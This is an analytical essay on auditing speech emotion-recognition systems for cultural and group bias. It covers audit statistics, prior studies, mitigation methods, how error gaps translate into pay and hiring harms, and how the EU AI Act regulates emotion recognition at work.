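If emotion-recognition errors on clips from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.2, an auditor needs at least 56 speakers per group, however many clips each one records. The dataset from Veliche and colleagues has about 26,500 clips, or roughly 45 per person, but with that correlation it would give only as much information as about 2,700 clips from different people. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, so an auditor should estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

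Detecting a gap as large as 80% versus 60% in detection rates takes only about 79 angry clips per group. But if 5% of calls are angry, listeners would have to go through nearly 1,600 calls per group to find them, and more if several came from the same people. Using the system's own scores to find likely angry calls would save time, but the auditor would also have to include a random sample of low-scoring calls and weight the results, or the audit would miss the anger that the system fails to detect.

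The auditor also has to choose the main comparison in advance. Four groups and five emotions give 20 group error rates to compare with the overall rate, and even if the system were perfectly fair, about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Shamsaie and Modarressi randomly reassign speakers to groups, keeping each speaker's clips together. They recalculate the gap after each of 10,000 shuffles. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling individual clips instead would treat the clips from a few unusual speakers as if they came from hundreds of independent people.

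Small studies often can't rule out a gap. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 deliberately expressed four emotions in Danish and English. The study found no significant differences between the languages or the age groups. But comparing two groups of 12 has 80% power only if the groups differ by about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. The language comparison is more sensitive because the same people spoke both languages, but it still can't rule out a moderate difference.

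### How close existing audits come

None of the closest audits compares a speech system's false positive rates between cultures using labels from people in each speaker's own community. Most don't compare cultures, don't use local labels or don't test speech.

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) trained systems on the English podcasts of MSP-Podcast, adapted them to a Taiwanese Mandarin corpus and tested them on men and women from both corpora. On the Taiwanese test set, one adaptation method gave a UAR for anger of 58% for men and 72% for women, while another gave 64% for men and 48% for women. Which gender had the lower score therefore depended on the method, and nobody could have predicted it from the language alone.

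They then applied reweighing, a standard correction that gives some training examples more influence than others to make gender less predictive of emotion. For anger, this lowered the difference between the shares of men and women that the system flagged from 0.38 to 0.16 on the English test set. On the Taiwanese test set, the difference fell from 0.53 to 0.32 by the researchers' own figures, although they describe this as no improvement. The correction therefore helped in both languages, but the remaining gap was twice as large in the new one.

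The results are also unstable. The paper reports this corrected system's Taiwanese results in two tables, and women score 8 points higher than men on anger in one and 8 points lower in the other. Since the comparison is between men and women, it can't show whether the system falsely flags Taiwanese speakers as a whole as angry more often than Americans.

Pang and colleagues compared genders in three languages, using scenes from *Friends* with matching Japanese and German speech. The Japanese and German clips keep the emotion labels of the English original. A Japanese actor may have delivered a line less angrily than the American actor did, and a system that correctly detected the difference would be marked wrong. Local listeners would have to relabel the clips before they could be used to compare cultures.

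*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* comes closer on labels and error rates, but it tested software that reads text. The researchers labelled tweets with many features of African American English using only the judgements of three annotators from that community. By those labels, a popular model called SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets that weren't angry, compared with 25% of such tweets in General American English.

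All the annotators labelled the General American tweets, so the two rates are based on labels from different groups of annotators. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because the community's annotators marked more anger than the outsiders did, which should reduce false positives. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* also found that the models' predictions were more closely associated with profanity and similar dialect features than the community's labels were. A speech system that uses words could make the same mistake. The tweets are old, though, from 2010 to 2014.

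The researchers also ran the model on 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles, and it predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). Most of these tweets had no emotion labels, so the correlation could include real differences in what people were writing about. The smaller labelled sample is much better evidence of unequal errors.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested accents using synthetic voices. They used a Google text-to-speech system to generate 28,800 clips of 120sentences, each spoken in 24 voices and ten styles, including angry and cheerful. The voices had General American, Indian, Spanish or Mandarin accents. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered questions about the sentences correctly 93.8% of the time for the American accent and 88.1% for the Mandarin one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 94.6% and 89.8% for the same two accents.

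Those are errors in understanding what was said. For recognising speaking style, which is closer to emotion, the researchers report results only by gender. Both models did 5 to 6 points better with female voices.

The researchers argue that the gap can't come only from a Google model performing better on Google's voices, because OpenAI's model has it too. But both models were tested on the same clips, so both would make more mistakes if the synthesiser produced less clear speech in a Mandarin accent. The researchers reduced this risk by regenerating clips that transcription software got wrong, and they found similar patterns in real speech, but they acknowledge that they couldn't eliminate the risk.

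Synthetic voices have a more basic limitation for a cultural audit. They let an auditor change the accent while keeping the words and style the same, which would help to isolate errors due to accent. But keeping the style the same also removes the cultural difference that the auditor is looking for. The "angry" Mandarin-accented voice expresses anger however Google's software renders it, and people from China may sound quite different when they are angry.

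Derington and colleagues used real voices with 31 accents, all reading the same English paragraph. These recordings have no emotion labels, so the tests compare how often a model gives each answer and can't show which answers are wrong. With only ten speakers per accent, the researchers had to allow large differences. A model could pass even if it labeled 10% of all the clips as angry but 32% of the clips with one accent. The researchers warn that passing the tests doesn't prove a model is fair.

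The SEWA collection of video chats is the best match on labels and speakers. Pairs of friends or relatives in several countries used their own webcams to discuss an advert for a water tap, and several native speakers rated how aroused and how pleasant each person seemed. For a competition, Ringeval and colleagues used recordings of Germans and Hungarians for training and added 70 Chinese people as a test group. But the competition ranked systems by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) on sound and video together, which doesn't measure how often a system flags a calm person. *An Efficient Multitask Learning Architecture for Affective Vocal Burst Analysis* (2022) describes a 2022 competition that also used separate reference labels for each of four countries, but only for sounds without words.

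In *Towards Intercultural Affect Recognition*, Mathur, Adolphs and Matarić (2022) used SEWA to train a model on each of six cultures and test it on all six. Every CCC was between −0.06 and 0.06, so none of the models tracked the ratings at all. The study is therefore not strong evidence against a cultural gap, even though a model trained on a foreign culture did at least as well as the local one in 27 of 30 cases. The features their method selected were also all visual, so the study provides little evidence about voices.

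A system that is inaccurate for every group can easily look fair. Derington and colleagues tested eleven models, and the one that passed the most fairness tests (98%) tied for the lowest accuracy. In the benchmark by Pang and colleagues, the model with the smallest gender gap was the least accurate on speech alone. An auditor should therefore report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

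### Reducing a gap

If an audit finds a gap, the simplest response is to set a different alert threshold for each group. In the worked example, a higher threshold could lower group B's false positive rate from 10% to 4%, but the share of the group's angry calls that the system detects would fall below the current 60%. The company would also have to record every worker's culture. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to change the model, for example by training it on more local speech.

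Some methods don't need information about groups. In *CO-VADA*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) first train a classifier briefly, expecting it to learn the most common patterns first, including misleading ones. Within each emotion, they separate the clips that are easy for this classifier from those that are hard. They then use voice-conversion software to give an easy clip the voice of a speaker from a hard one, keep its emotion label and add the result to the training data. The final model is therefore trained on each emotion in a wider range of voices.

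CO-VADA was tested on training data that was deliberately made very unbalanced. In one corpus, only 12 angry clips by women were left, compared with 240 by men. In that corpus, CO-VADA balanced accuracy and fairness across gender, race and age better than six other methods that don't need group labels.

Tsai and colleagues didn't test voice conversion across cultures, and there is reason to doubt it would work as well there. It changes who seems to be speaking but is meant to preserve how they express the emotion. It could train a system to associate anger with women's voices too, but if all the angry clips come from Americans, the converted clips will still sound angry in an American way.

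Other methods add a penalty for unequal errors during training. Pang and colleagues penalise the largest difference between men's and women's average training errors in any language, so that a small gap in English can't make up for a large one in Japanese. With a strong fixed penalty, the average gender gap using speech alone fell from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but the F1 score also fell, from 47.5% to 29.7%. When they adjusted the penalty during training, the F1 score rose to 51.4%, but the gap fell only to 4.3 points. A developer could use the same penalty for cultural groups if the training data included enough speech from each.

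Shamsaie and Modarressi add a small trained module to an existing speech model to separate what people say, who is speaking and how they say it. On real recordings from one acted corpus, this reduced the gender gap in UAR from 4.4 to 1.8 points. They didn't report whether it reduced differences in emotion errors between accents.

Reducing the gap between groups doesn't guarantee fair treatment of each person. For example, a developer could lower group B's average false positive rate by fixing errors on its most typical speakers, while its least typical speakers get flagged as often as before. *Only Subsets Matters* notes earlier suggestions that group and individual fairness may be incompatible, and proposes a two-stage method to address both.

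Methods that equalise error rates also depend on the labels that define an error. If only people from outside the cultural group supplied the labels, a developer could equalise the error rates and report that the gap was gone, even though the system still flagged the call-centre worker's friendly speech.

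## Whether lost accuracy predicts harm in use

An audit can show that a system marks one group's calm speech as angry more often than another's. That doesn't yet show that the group will be worse off when a company uses the system. Four more things have to be true:

1. Somebody makes a decision that depends on the system's output.
2. The system's mistakes turn that decision against the group.
3. Nobody corrects the mistakes in time.
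4. The people affected lose something, such as pay, a job or several weeks' benefit.

If a company penalises workers for each flagged call, the expected loss on a calm call is

$$\text{loss}=f\times u\times(1-c)\times v$$

Here $f$ is the false positive rate, $u$ the chance that the company acts on a flag, $c$ the chance that somebody corrects a wrong flag first, and $v$ the cost of one penalty. An audit of the software measures only $f$, which was 4% for group A and 10% for group B in the audit example. Suppose the company acts on half of all flags, a fifth of the wrong ones get corrected and each penalty costs £5. Over 950 calm calls per group, group A loses £76 and group B loses £190. If supervisors never open the alerts, $u$ is zero and neither group loses anything.

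### Whether anybody acts on the score

Call centres in Britain do seem to act on these scores. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded, which typically includes sentiment analysis (software that rates how positive or negative a conversation is). Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them.

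The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said sentiment-related metrics can affect variable pay by up to 40%. Some workers had seen unexplained drops in their scores since the software arrived.

This is good evidence that the scores matter to workers, but weak evidence about tone of voice. Suppliers and managers typically told staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. The representatives suspected that it also judges tone and reacts to accents. The research didn't show that it does, and didn't measure error rates by accent or culture. The 40% figure comes from interviews, not pay records.

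If the managers are right, a bright, carrying voice could not directly lower the call-centre worker's score. An accent still could, because software that scores words usually has to transcribe them first. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major transcription systems make far more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. It also reports that some employers use AI to score interview answers on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and that schools use voice software for oral reading tests. A wrong transcript could therefore lose someone a job or lower their grade, even if no software misjudged an emotion.

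A Hungarian case more clearly involves tone. According to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's site, Budapest Bank ran software every night on its new customer-service recordings. The software searched for keywords and guessed each customer's emotional state. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose from the list whom to call back. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the bank also used the results to rate its call-handling staff's work.

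People can also learn to discount what software tells them. From 2007, British local authorities tried out voice risk analysis, a system that treats changes in vocal stress as a sign that a person may be lying. *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) studied its use in four areas on people claiming help with rent and council tax. Staff began each call with harmless questions, such as the claimant's name and address, so that the software could measure the claimant's normal voice. They heard a beep when the claimant's voice differed from this in a later answer.

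The staff came to have a low opinion of the beeps. They reported that coughs, wind, televisions and even their own voices triggered them. They ranked the beeps last among the parts of the process that helped to identify ineligible claims, after talking by phone, the script and suspicious behaviour such as long pauses, in that order. They combined the beeps with their own judgement to decide whether a claim was high risk. An auditor who measured how often the software beeped at honest people would therefore have overestimated how often those people came under suspicion.

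### How the decision rule changes the damage

Many employers set a limit on flags or rank workers against one another, rather than penalising each flag separately. The same errors then have quite different effects.

Suppose the two groups in the audit example are call-centre workers who are angry equally often. The system flags 7.8% of group A's calls and 12.5% of group B's. If the company penalises everyone flagged on more than 10% of their calls, it penalises the typical worker in group B but not the typical worker in group A. With a limit of 15%, it penalises neither, although the system makes the same mistakes.

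Flag rates also vary among workers within a group. If these rates roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the shares of workers penalised are as follows.

| Limit on flagged calls | Group A penalised | Group B penalised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 97% | 21 |
| 10% | 29% | 73% | 44 |
| 15% | 4% | 27% | 23 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 3% | 3 |

The gap is widest when the limit falls between the two averages. A lenient limit penalises fewer people, but almost all of them are from group B. At 20%, group B's workers are nearly 30 times as likely as group A's to lose pay. Whether that is better than the 10% limit depends on whether one cares more about how many people are penalised or which group they come from.

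Now suppose the company has no fixed limit and instead withholds a bonus from the most-flagged fifth of its staff. In an office with equal numbers from each group, about 34% of group B and 6% of group A would lose the bonus. In an office with only one group, 20% would lose it, whichever group it was. If the company ranks workers only against colleagues with the same error rates, the errors don't change the group's average ranking.

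The ranking can still be unfair to individuals. In group B, 95 of every 125 flags are false, so in an office where everyone belongs to group B, a worker's rank depends mostly on how often the system misreads that worker's ordinary voice. An audit that compared only group averages would miss this problem.

Hiring data show how much the unit of decision matters. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications processed by one American supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and employers were then unlikely to consider the applicant further.

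Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, which passes the test in American guidelines, where a ratio below 80% is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Because employers hire for particular jobs, the researchers also compared the rates for each position. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

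Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains how this can happen. If the models often recommend Black applicants for warehouse work and seldom for finance, the two patterns cancel out in the total. An emotion-recognition system could likewise look harmless across all of a supplier's customers while one company's settings produced a large gap among its staff. The applicants in the study played games and didn't have their voices scored, so it provides no estimate of the size of such a gap.

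### Mistakes that favour the group with lower accuracy

A group can benefit when a model makes more errors on its members. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring (2026)* tested an AI model on essays from TOEFL, an English test made by ETS, which had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. For low-band essays, the model agreed with ETS on 66% of those by native speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, but on only 48% of those by native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish. Because low is the lowest band, the model's errors on these essays placed them in a higher band than ETS had, so the European-language group benefited more often.

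All of the model's mistakes on these low-band essays moved the writer up. It placed 52% of the Europeans in a higher band than ETS had, compared with 34% of the East Asians. The average difference in raw scores behind these results was only 0.21 points. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model treated the Europeans worse, even though its mistakes raised them more often. In the high band, mistakes could only move writers down, and the model was more accurate for the Europeans, so the East Asians were at a disadvantage in both bands.

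For speech, which error is more harmful depends on what the user does with the output. If Budapest Bank's software wrongly marked a customer as angry, the customer might get a courtesy call, while an angry customer it missed might get no call. Missed anger could therefore be the more harmful error for customers. For the worker on the same call, wrongly detected anger could be more harmful, because it might lower the worker's quality rating.

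The call-centre worker's case is simpler because a false anger flag can only count against the worker. In job interviews and tests, too, it is usually clear that a low score is bad for the speaker. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study of such scores, in which Google's and OpenAI's models scored Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower than American and British speakers who read the same words.

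Because the script was identical, the difference in scores cannot be explained by some speakers giving better answers. The difference is also in a direction that would hurt real candidates, so the study is better evidence for the second condition than any drop in accuracy between two corpora. However, it concerns accents and the scoring of answers, not emotion, and a candidate with a lower score loses the job only if the difference moves them below the employer's cut-off or below a rival.

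An employer also cannot assume that a gap in one task carries over to another. *VIBE (2026)* compared how much several audio models' answers varied with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 non-native speakers of English, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models' ranking from most to least biased was fairly stable between two sets of recordings, so a buyer could use such a test to choose between products, but it would be a poor way to estimate the size of the gap in a task it left out.

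The size of the difference also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Voice Behind the Words (2026)* examined the advice that speech models give to people with six accents. One model's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for its best-served accent (Southern British) than for its worst-served one (Eastern European), while another model's gap was 0.14 points. Politeness hardly varied, and 88% of the paired comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie. When an AI judge picked the worst answer in each of 238 groups, it chose the reply to the Eastern European accent 52 times and the reply to the Chinese accent 45 times. About 40 would be expected if accent made no difference, and the study found that these preferences were not statistically significant. These results don't support a general claim that speech models treat foreign accents badly. Anyone applying the University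 of Washington result to a call centre would first need to test it on the particular system and task.

### Who corrects the mistakes

Human review can remove most of the harm if the reviewers are accurate and check every flag. Suppose a manager listens to every flagged call in the audit example and always upholds the correct flags.

| What the manager does | Group A's calls still flagged | Group B's calls still flagged |
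|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Overturns 80% of false flags in both groups | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Overturns 80% of group A's false flags and 20% of group B's | 4.8% | 10.6% |

In the middle row, the groups barely differ, although the software is as biased as before. The last row shows what might happen if the manager grew up with the same vocal style as the people who labelled the training data. That manager would hear anger where the software detected it, confirm the flag in good faith, and leave group B above the 10% limit.

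Pannini and Benassi found that workers in some call centres can ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, while in others such a review is hard to get. Feelings about sentiment analysis were less negative where managers could correct the software and workers could challenge it more easily. This finding doesn't show how many wrong scores the managers caught. Many managers also seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the software scores calls.

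Workers can't ask for a review of something they don't know about. CWU's *T&FS*, a page from the British Communication Workers Union, describes a 2024 survey of the union's members in telecoms and financial services. Of those surveyed, 79.3% were unaware of new technology at work and of their ability to challenge it, and 87% were unaware of what data their employer collected about them. The union has an interest in such numbers, and the questions covered all workplace technology, not just emotion recognition. Still, the results make it doubtful that appeals alone would catch most errors.

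Reviewers who know the software's result may also be influenced by it. An official who hears a beep may listen harder to the next answer and notice a hesitation they would otherwise have missed. Coventry and Doncaster tested for this in the benefits pilots. When a first call led to a second, an officer who knew nothing about what had been said also visited the claimant at home. Officers visited 5% of the fast-tracked claimants too, which could reveal cases the software had missed. A call centre could run a similar check by giving the manager a mix of flagged and unflagged calls with the scores hidden.

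An employer can also respond to an error by moving the employee instead of fixing the software. In an account published by ACLU of Florida, a Deaf employee of the software company Intuit describes a program that measured how closely staff followed their call scripts. It didn't recognise the employee's speech accurately because of a Deaf accent. By this account, Intuit left the problem uncorrected and moved the employee to a role without customer calls. The program would then stop scoring the employee, so a check of its current error rate would miss these errors.

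### What people lose

The benefits pilots come closest to showing the consequences of a mistaken inference from the voice. Claimants judged to be low risk got a quick decision. Staff in Aberdeen recorded one claim that took 23 minutes from the first call to the end of processing, while the old procedure could take six to eight weeks. Claimants judged to be high risk might face a second call, a request for documents, a formal interview or a home visit. In Barking and Dagenham, they had to ring back within 24 hours for the second call. If they didn't, the council sent a letter offering one more chance before it cancelled the claim.

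Some staff saw it as a success when people they had doubts about never called back. But an honest person who is short of time or frightened of officials may also give up, and the council's records would look the same in both cases. Adams and colleagues wanted to interview people the process had wrongly marked as high risk, but they got records for hardly any such people and interviewed none. All 43 claimants in the study had been judged low risk, so their generally favourable views are weak evidence of how the process affected the people most likely to have suffered.

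People with strong accents could lose out even if the software never wrongly flagged them. Staff could offer to take a claimant out of the process if they thought that an accent, poor English or a speech impediment was making the software unreliable. This protected the claimant from a wrong flag but sent them back to the slow procedure. An audit of the remaining calls might have found equal error rates for everyone, while people with strong accents waited weeks longer for their money. Staff at Capita, the company that supplied the software, held some calls in Spanish and Punjabi but lacked the resources to cover every language.

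After the pilots, the Department for Work and Pensions stated in *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011 (2011)* that it could not conclude that the technology worked "effectively and consistently in a benefits environment", and had decided not to use it. According to Benefits and Work's *DWP ditches lie detector plans*, only five of 23 pilots showed any success.

In hiring, the harm can be a missed promotion. A complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) concerns D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who had worked at Intuit for several years with good feedback and annual bonuses. When she applied to become a seasonal manager, she had to take an automated video interview run by another company, HireVue. Intuit turned her down. The complaint alleges that HireVue's system was unlikely to recognise and analyse her speech accurately. According to the National Law Review, it also alleges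 that Intuit refused her request for human-made captions and that the automated feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

If the allegations are true, all four conditions held in this case. However, the alleged fault was in recognising a Deaf speaker's words, not in judging emotion across cultures. Missing captions could also have lowered her score even if the software had understood everything she said. The case shows that a speech-recognition error could plausibly lead to a lost promotion, but not how often this happens.

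Losses grow when many employers use the same supplier. In the pymetrics data, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions received a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than expected by chance. Some models screened applicants for several companies, and the supplier reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. If call centres bought their emotion-recognition systems from one supplier, a worker whose voice was classified as angry at one employer might get the same result at the next, and changing jobs would then not help.

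### Harm without error and error without harm

One objection to the whole inference is that accurate systems can also harm people. Suppose the call-centre worker really is irritated one morning but hides it so well that no customer notices. A poor system would miss the irritation, while an excellent one would report it to the supervisor, leaving the worker with less privacy and perhaps less pay.

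The Budapest Bank case was about harm of this kind. The Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank about €650,000. The bank had not told its customers about the analysis, had given them no way to object to it, and had not put its safeguards into practice. The same complaints would have applied to a perfectly accurate system run in the same way. The authority did remark that such software may be biased, but the published summary of its decision gives no error rates, for customers in general or for any group.

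The harm may also come from information that nobody meant to collect. He, Qi and colleagues point out in *The Model Hears You* that newer audio models process speech directly instead of transcribing it first, so they retain details such as intonation and the presence of other people in the room. A company that wants only a summary of each call may end up holding clues to its workers' identity, health or state of mind. The researchers therefore argue that developers should follow the principle of least privilege, giving a system access only to what its task requires.

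Reducing a group's errors can also expose it to more surveillance. If a developer gave group B the same error rates as group A, group B's false flags would fall from 95 to 38 per 1,000 calls, but its correct flags would rise from 30 to 40. Most people would call that an improvement, but the ten extra correct flags are part of it only if the company should be penalising irritation at all, which an accuracy audit cannot determine.

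The opposite objection is that inaccurate systems often have no effect because people ignore them. The benefits staff ignored stray beeps, for example, and no doubt some call-centre dashboards go unread. Not every measured gap should therefore be treated as a harm. But the objection is weak where a formula feeds the score directly into somebody's bonus, because nobody has the chance to ignore it. The way scores are used can also change even if the software doesn't. A manager who now treats them as a curiosity may have to use them next year to decide redundancies.

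Both objections are sound. The first means that a system can pass an audit and still be unsafe to use on people, and the second that it can fail one without having hurt anybody. But accuracy can still matter where pay depends on scores that nobody reviews. There, a higher false positive rate for one group will normally lower that group's pay, unless the company compares the group's members only with one another. The evidence so far doesn't settle how many workplaces use scores this way.

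### The study that would connect an audit to outcomes

The existing studies each cover part of the chain. Pannini and Benassi have accounts of pay but no error rates. Bommasani and colleagues have millions of recommendations but not the employers' final decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) comes nearest to following people through a whole process. It reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency that covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022 and seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of a shortlist.

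Overall, the agency's outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. An analyst chose the search terms, a commercial platform returned matching profiles, and the analyst picked from them without written criteria. Testing the platform alone would have missed the analysts' choices, and the agency couldn't have tested it properly because the supplier didn't disclose how the matching worked. The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a 2017 audit would have been a poor guide to the 2022 results.

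Even this audit mostly covers outcomes only up to the shortlist, because the agency didn't systematically record what happened afterwards. For emotion recognition, researchers need to track outcomes through to pay and separate the software's effect from everything else that affects pay. A randomised rollout with a built-in audit would let them do both.

The researchers would first audit the system on recordings from each call centre, labelled by people from the workers' own communities. The software would then score every call, but only supervisors of randomly chosen teams would see the scores or use them to set bonuses. The company would log each flag, who looked at it, whether a manager overturned it and what the worker was paid. The results might look like this, using invented figures.

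| Average monthly bonus | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors can't see the scores | £180 | £176 | £4 |
| Supervisors can see the scores | £178 | £158 | £20 |

The scores add £16 to the gap. The other £4 was there already, perhaps because some customers rate foreign workers lower. Without the first row, the study would have attributed the whole £20 to the software. To protect workers during the trial, the company could record the month's decisions and then top up any bonus that the scores had reduced.

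One company could show in this way that its own system costs group B money. It couldn't show that audits predict harm, because it would have only one audit result and one change in pay. To test that, researchers would need many call centres with different systems, rules and staff. They could check whether the centres with the largest gaps in false positive rates also had the largest increases in the pay gap. If not, they could find the reason in the logs, for example that supervisors ignored the flags or managers overturned the wrong ones. Companies that score every call already have the recordings, scores and payroll, but they would still have to collect labels from the right listeners and ask workers to volunteer where they grew up.

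## How the law treats cultural differences in emotional expression

European legislators cite cultural variation as a reason to distrust emotion-recognition systems. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans software that infers emotions from voices or faces at work and in education, and sets conditions for using it elsewhere. Britain has no such ban and relies on general data protection law, so an employer who used this software on call-centre workers could break the law in Dublin but might not in London.

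### The reasons for the European ban

The recitals of an EU regulation explain why legislators adopted its rules but create no duties themselves. *Recital 44* of the AI Act cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion-recognition systems, because emotional expression varies considerably across cultures and situations and even within one person. It also lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings. It concludes that the systems may discriminate and intrude on people's rights, and that the imbalance of power at work and in education makes unfair treatment more likely.

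The recital's reasoning is close to the argument in four premises, but it says less about the steps between them. The word "considerably" is too strong for the best-controlled evidence on voices, in which actors from five nations differed only subtly. The recital also leaves out differences between people who share a culture, which mattered more than culture in the 24 corpora that van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri combined. It is more careful about harm and says only that discrimination may follow.

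Article 5(1)(f) responds to these concerns with a ban, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using a system for the prohibited purpose. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Wolters Kluwer).

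The imbalance of power is a better explanation than cultural variation for why the ban covers only work and education. An employee who dislikes the analysis may have to give up a job to avoid it, while a customer can usually take their business elsewhere. Cultural variation can't explain the limit, because customers' voices vary between cultures as much as employees' voices do, and the same software is no more reliable for customers than for employees.

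Where the ban applies, an accuracy audit can't make a system legal, because Article 5(1)(f) doesn't set an acceptable error rate. An employer couldn't use the system to monitor staff even if its false positive rate were zero for every group. A regulator only has to show what the system does and where the employer uses it, not that error rates differ between groups. Audits still matter for systems that qualify for an exception. For example, software that helps a therapist treat patients could be legal and still misread patients from some cultures.

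### Three cases from one phone call

In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the banned practices. They aren't binding, but their call-centre example is unusually close to the worker's case.

CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives the same example. An employer in the EU therefore can't give the worker an anger score of 0.8 and alert the supervisor. The ban also covers recruitment and probation.

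The guidelines allow some use for training, but according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the results must not reach the human resources department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. This allowance has a weak legal basis, because the Act's prohibition makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. Its limits would also be hard to enforce in an office where the same person coaches and rates the staff.

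A supplier might try to avoid the ban by replacing the software's anger score with a "raised voice" alert. Under *Recital 18*, which DATUREX reproduces, detecting a raised voice or a whisper isn't emotion recognition unless somebody uses it to infer an emotion. A worker with a bright, carrying voice might get just as many alerts as before, and the supervisor would then judge the worker to be angry. The ban should still apply if the company uses the alerts to find angry staff, but a regulator would have to prove that purpose.

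The same company is allowed to use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, because customers aren't at work. The recording includes both the employee and the customer, so the software would have to separate their voices and score only the customer's.

Workers could still lose pay when the software scores only customers' voices. Suppose a company cuts bonuses when the software labels customers as angry, and it often mislabels the ordinary speech of customers from one country this way. Workers who serve many of those customers would earn less. The ban on inferring employees' emotions doesn't clearly cover this.

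The guidelines also exclude emotion detection in an online language course from the ban, which does cover its use in university admission tests. But people learning a language often come from a different culture than its native speakers, so the errors that worried the legislators are likely in such a course.

Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data includes voices, faces and the way a person types, but the guidelines exclude inferences from written text, such as a transcript. An employer therefore can't use AI to infer an employee's mood from their typing rhythm, but can use it to infer their mood from the words they typed.

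A transcript is a less clear case than an email because software produced it from a voice. The system that assigns the score probably falls outside the ban if it receives only the words, but falls within it if it also receives the sound, as many recent audio models do.

Using transcripts instead of audio prevents errors about pitch and loudness, but a system can still misinterpret words. Transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents, and a text model can mistake a dialect for anger, as SpanEmo did with tweets in African American English. The legal distinction depends on the kind of data a system uses, so it doesn't reliably separate systems that make unequal errors from systems that don't. Software that rates employees from transcripts would still have to meet some conditions because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools for monitoring and evaluating workers.

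### The conditions for permitted uses

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is classed as high-risk. Suppliers must use training and test data that represent the people the system will score and take into account the place and setting where it will be used. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and state how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. They must design the system so that a person can oversee it and override its results. The company that uses it must assign competent people to do this.

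These duties would push suppliers towards audits that compare errors between groups. But they set no maximum gap in false positive rates, and they don't specify whose labels determine what counts as an error, so a supplier could still test a system against outsiders' labels.

The EU delayed most of these duties in 2026, and the dates now differ widely.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
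| Duty to tell people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including those for software that manages workers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation did not change the ban on emotion recognition. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the duty to inform people, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

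Many systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. If a supplier has legally sold one unit of a system before that date, it can keep selling the same system without meeting those duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. It is unclear whether retraining the system on new voices would count as such a change. If it did, a supplier that added local speech to reduce a cultural gap in accuracy would take on duties that a supplier with an unchanged, less accurate system avoids.

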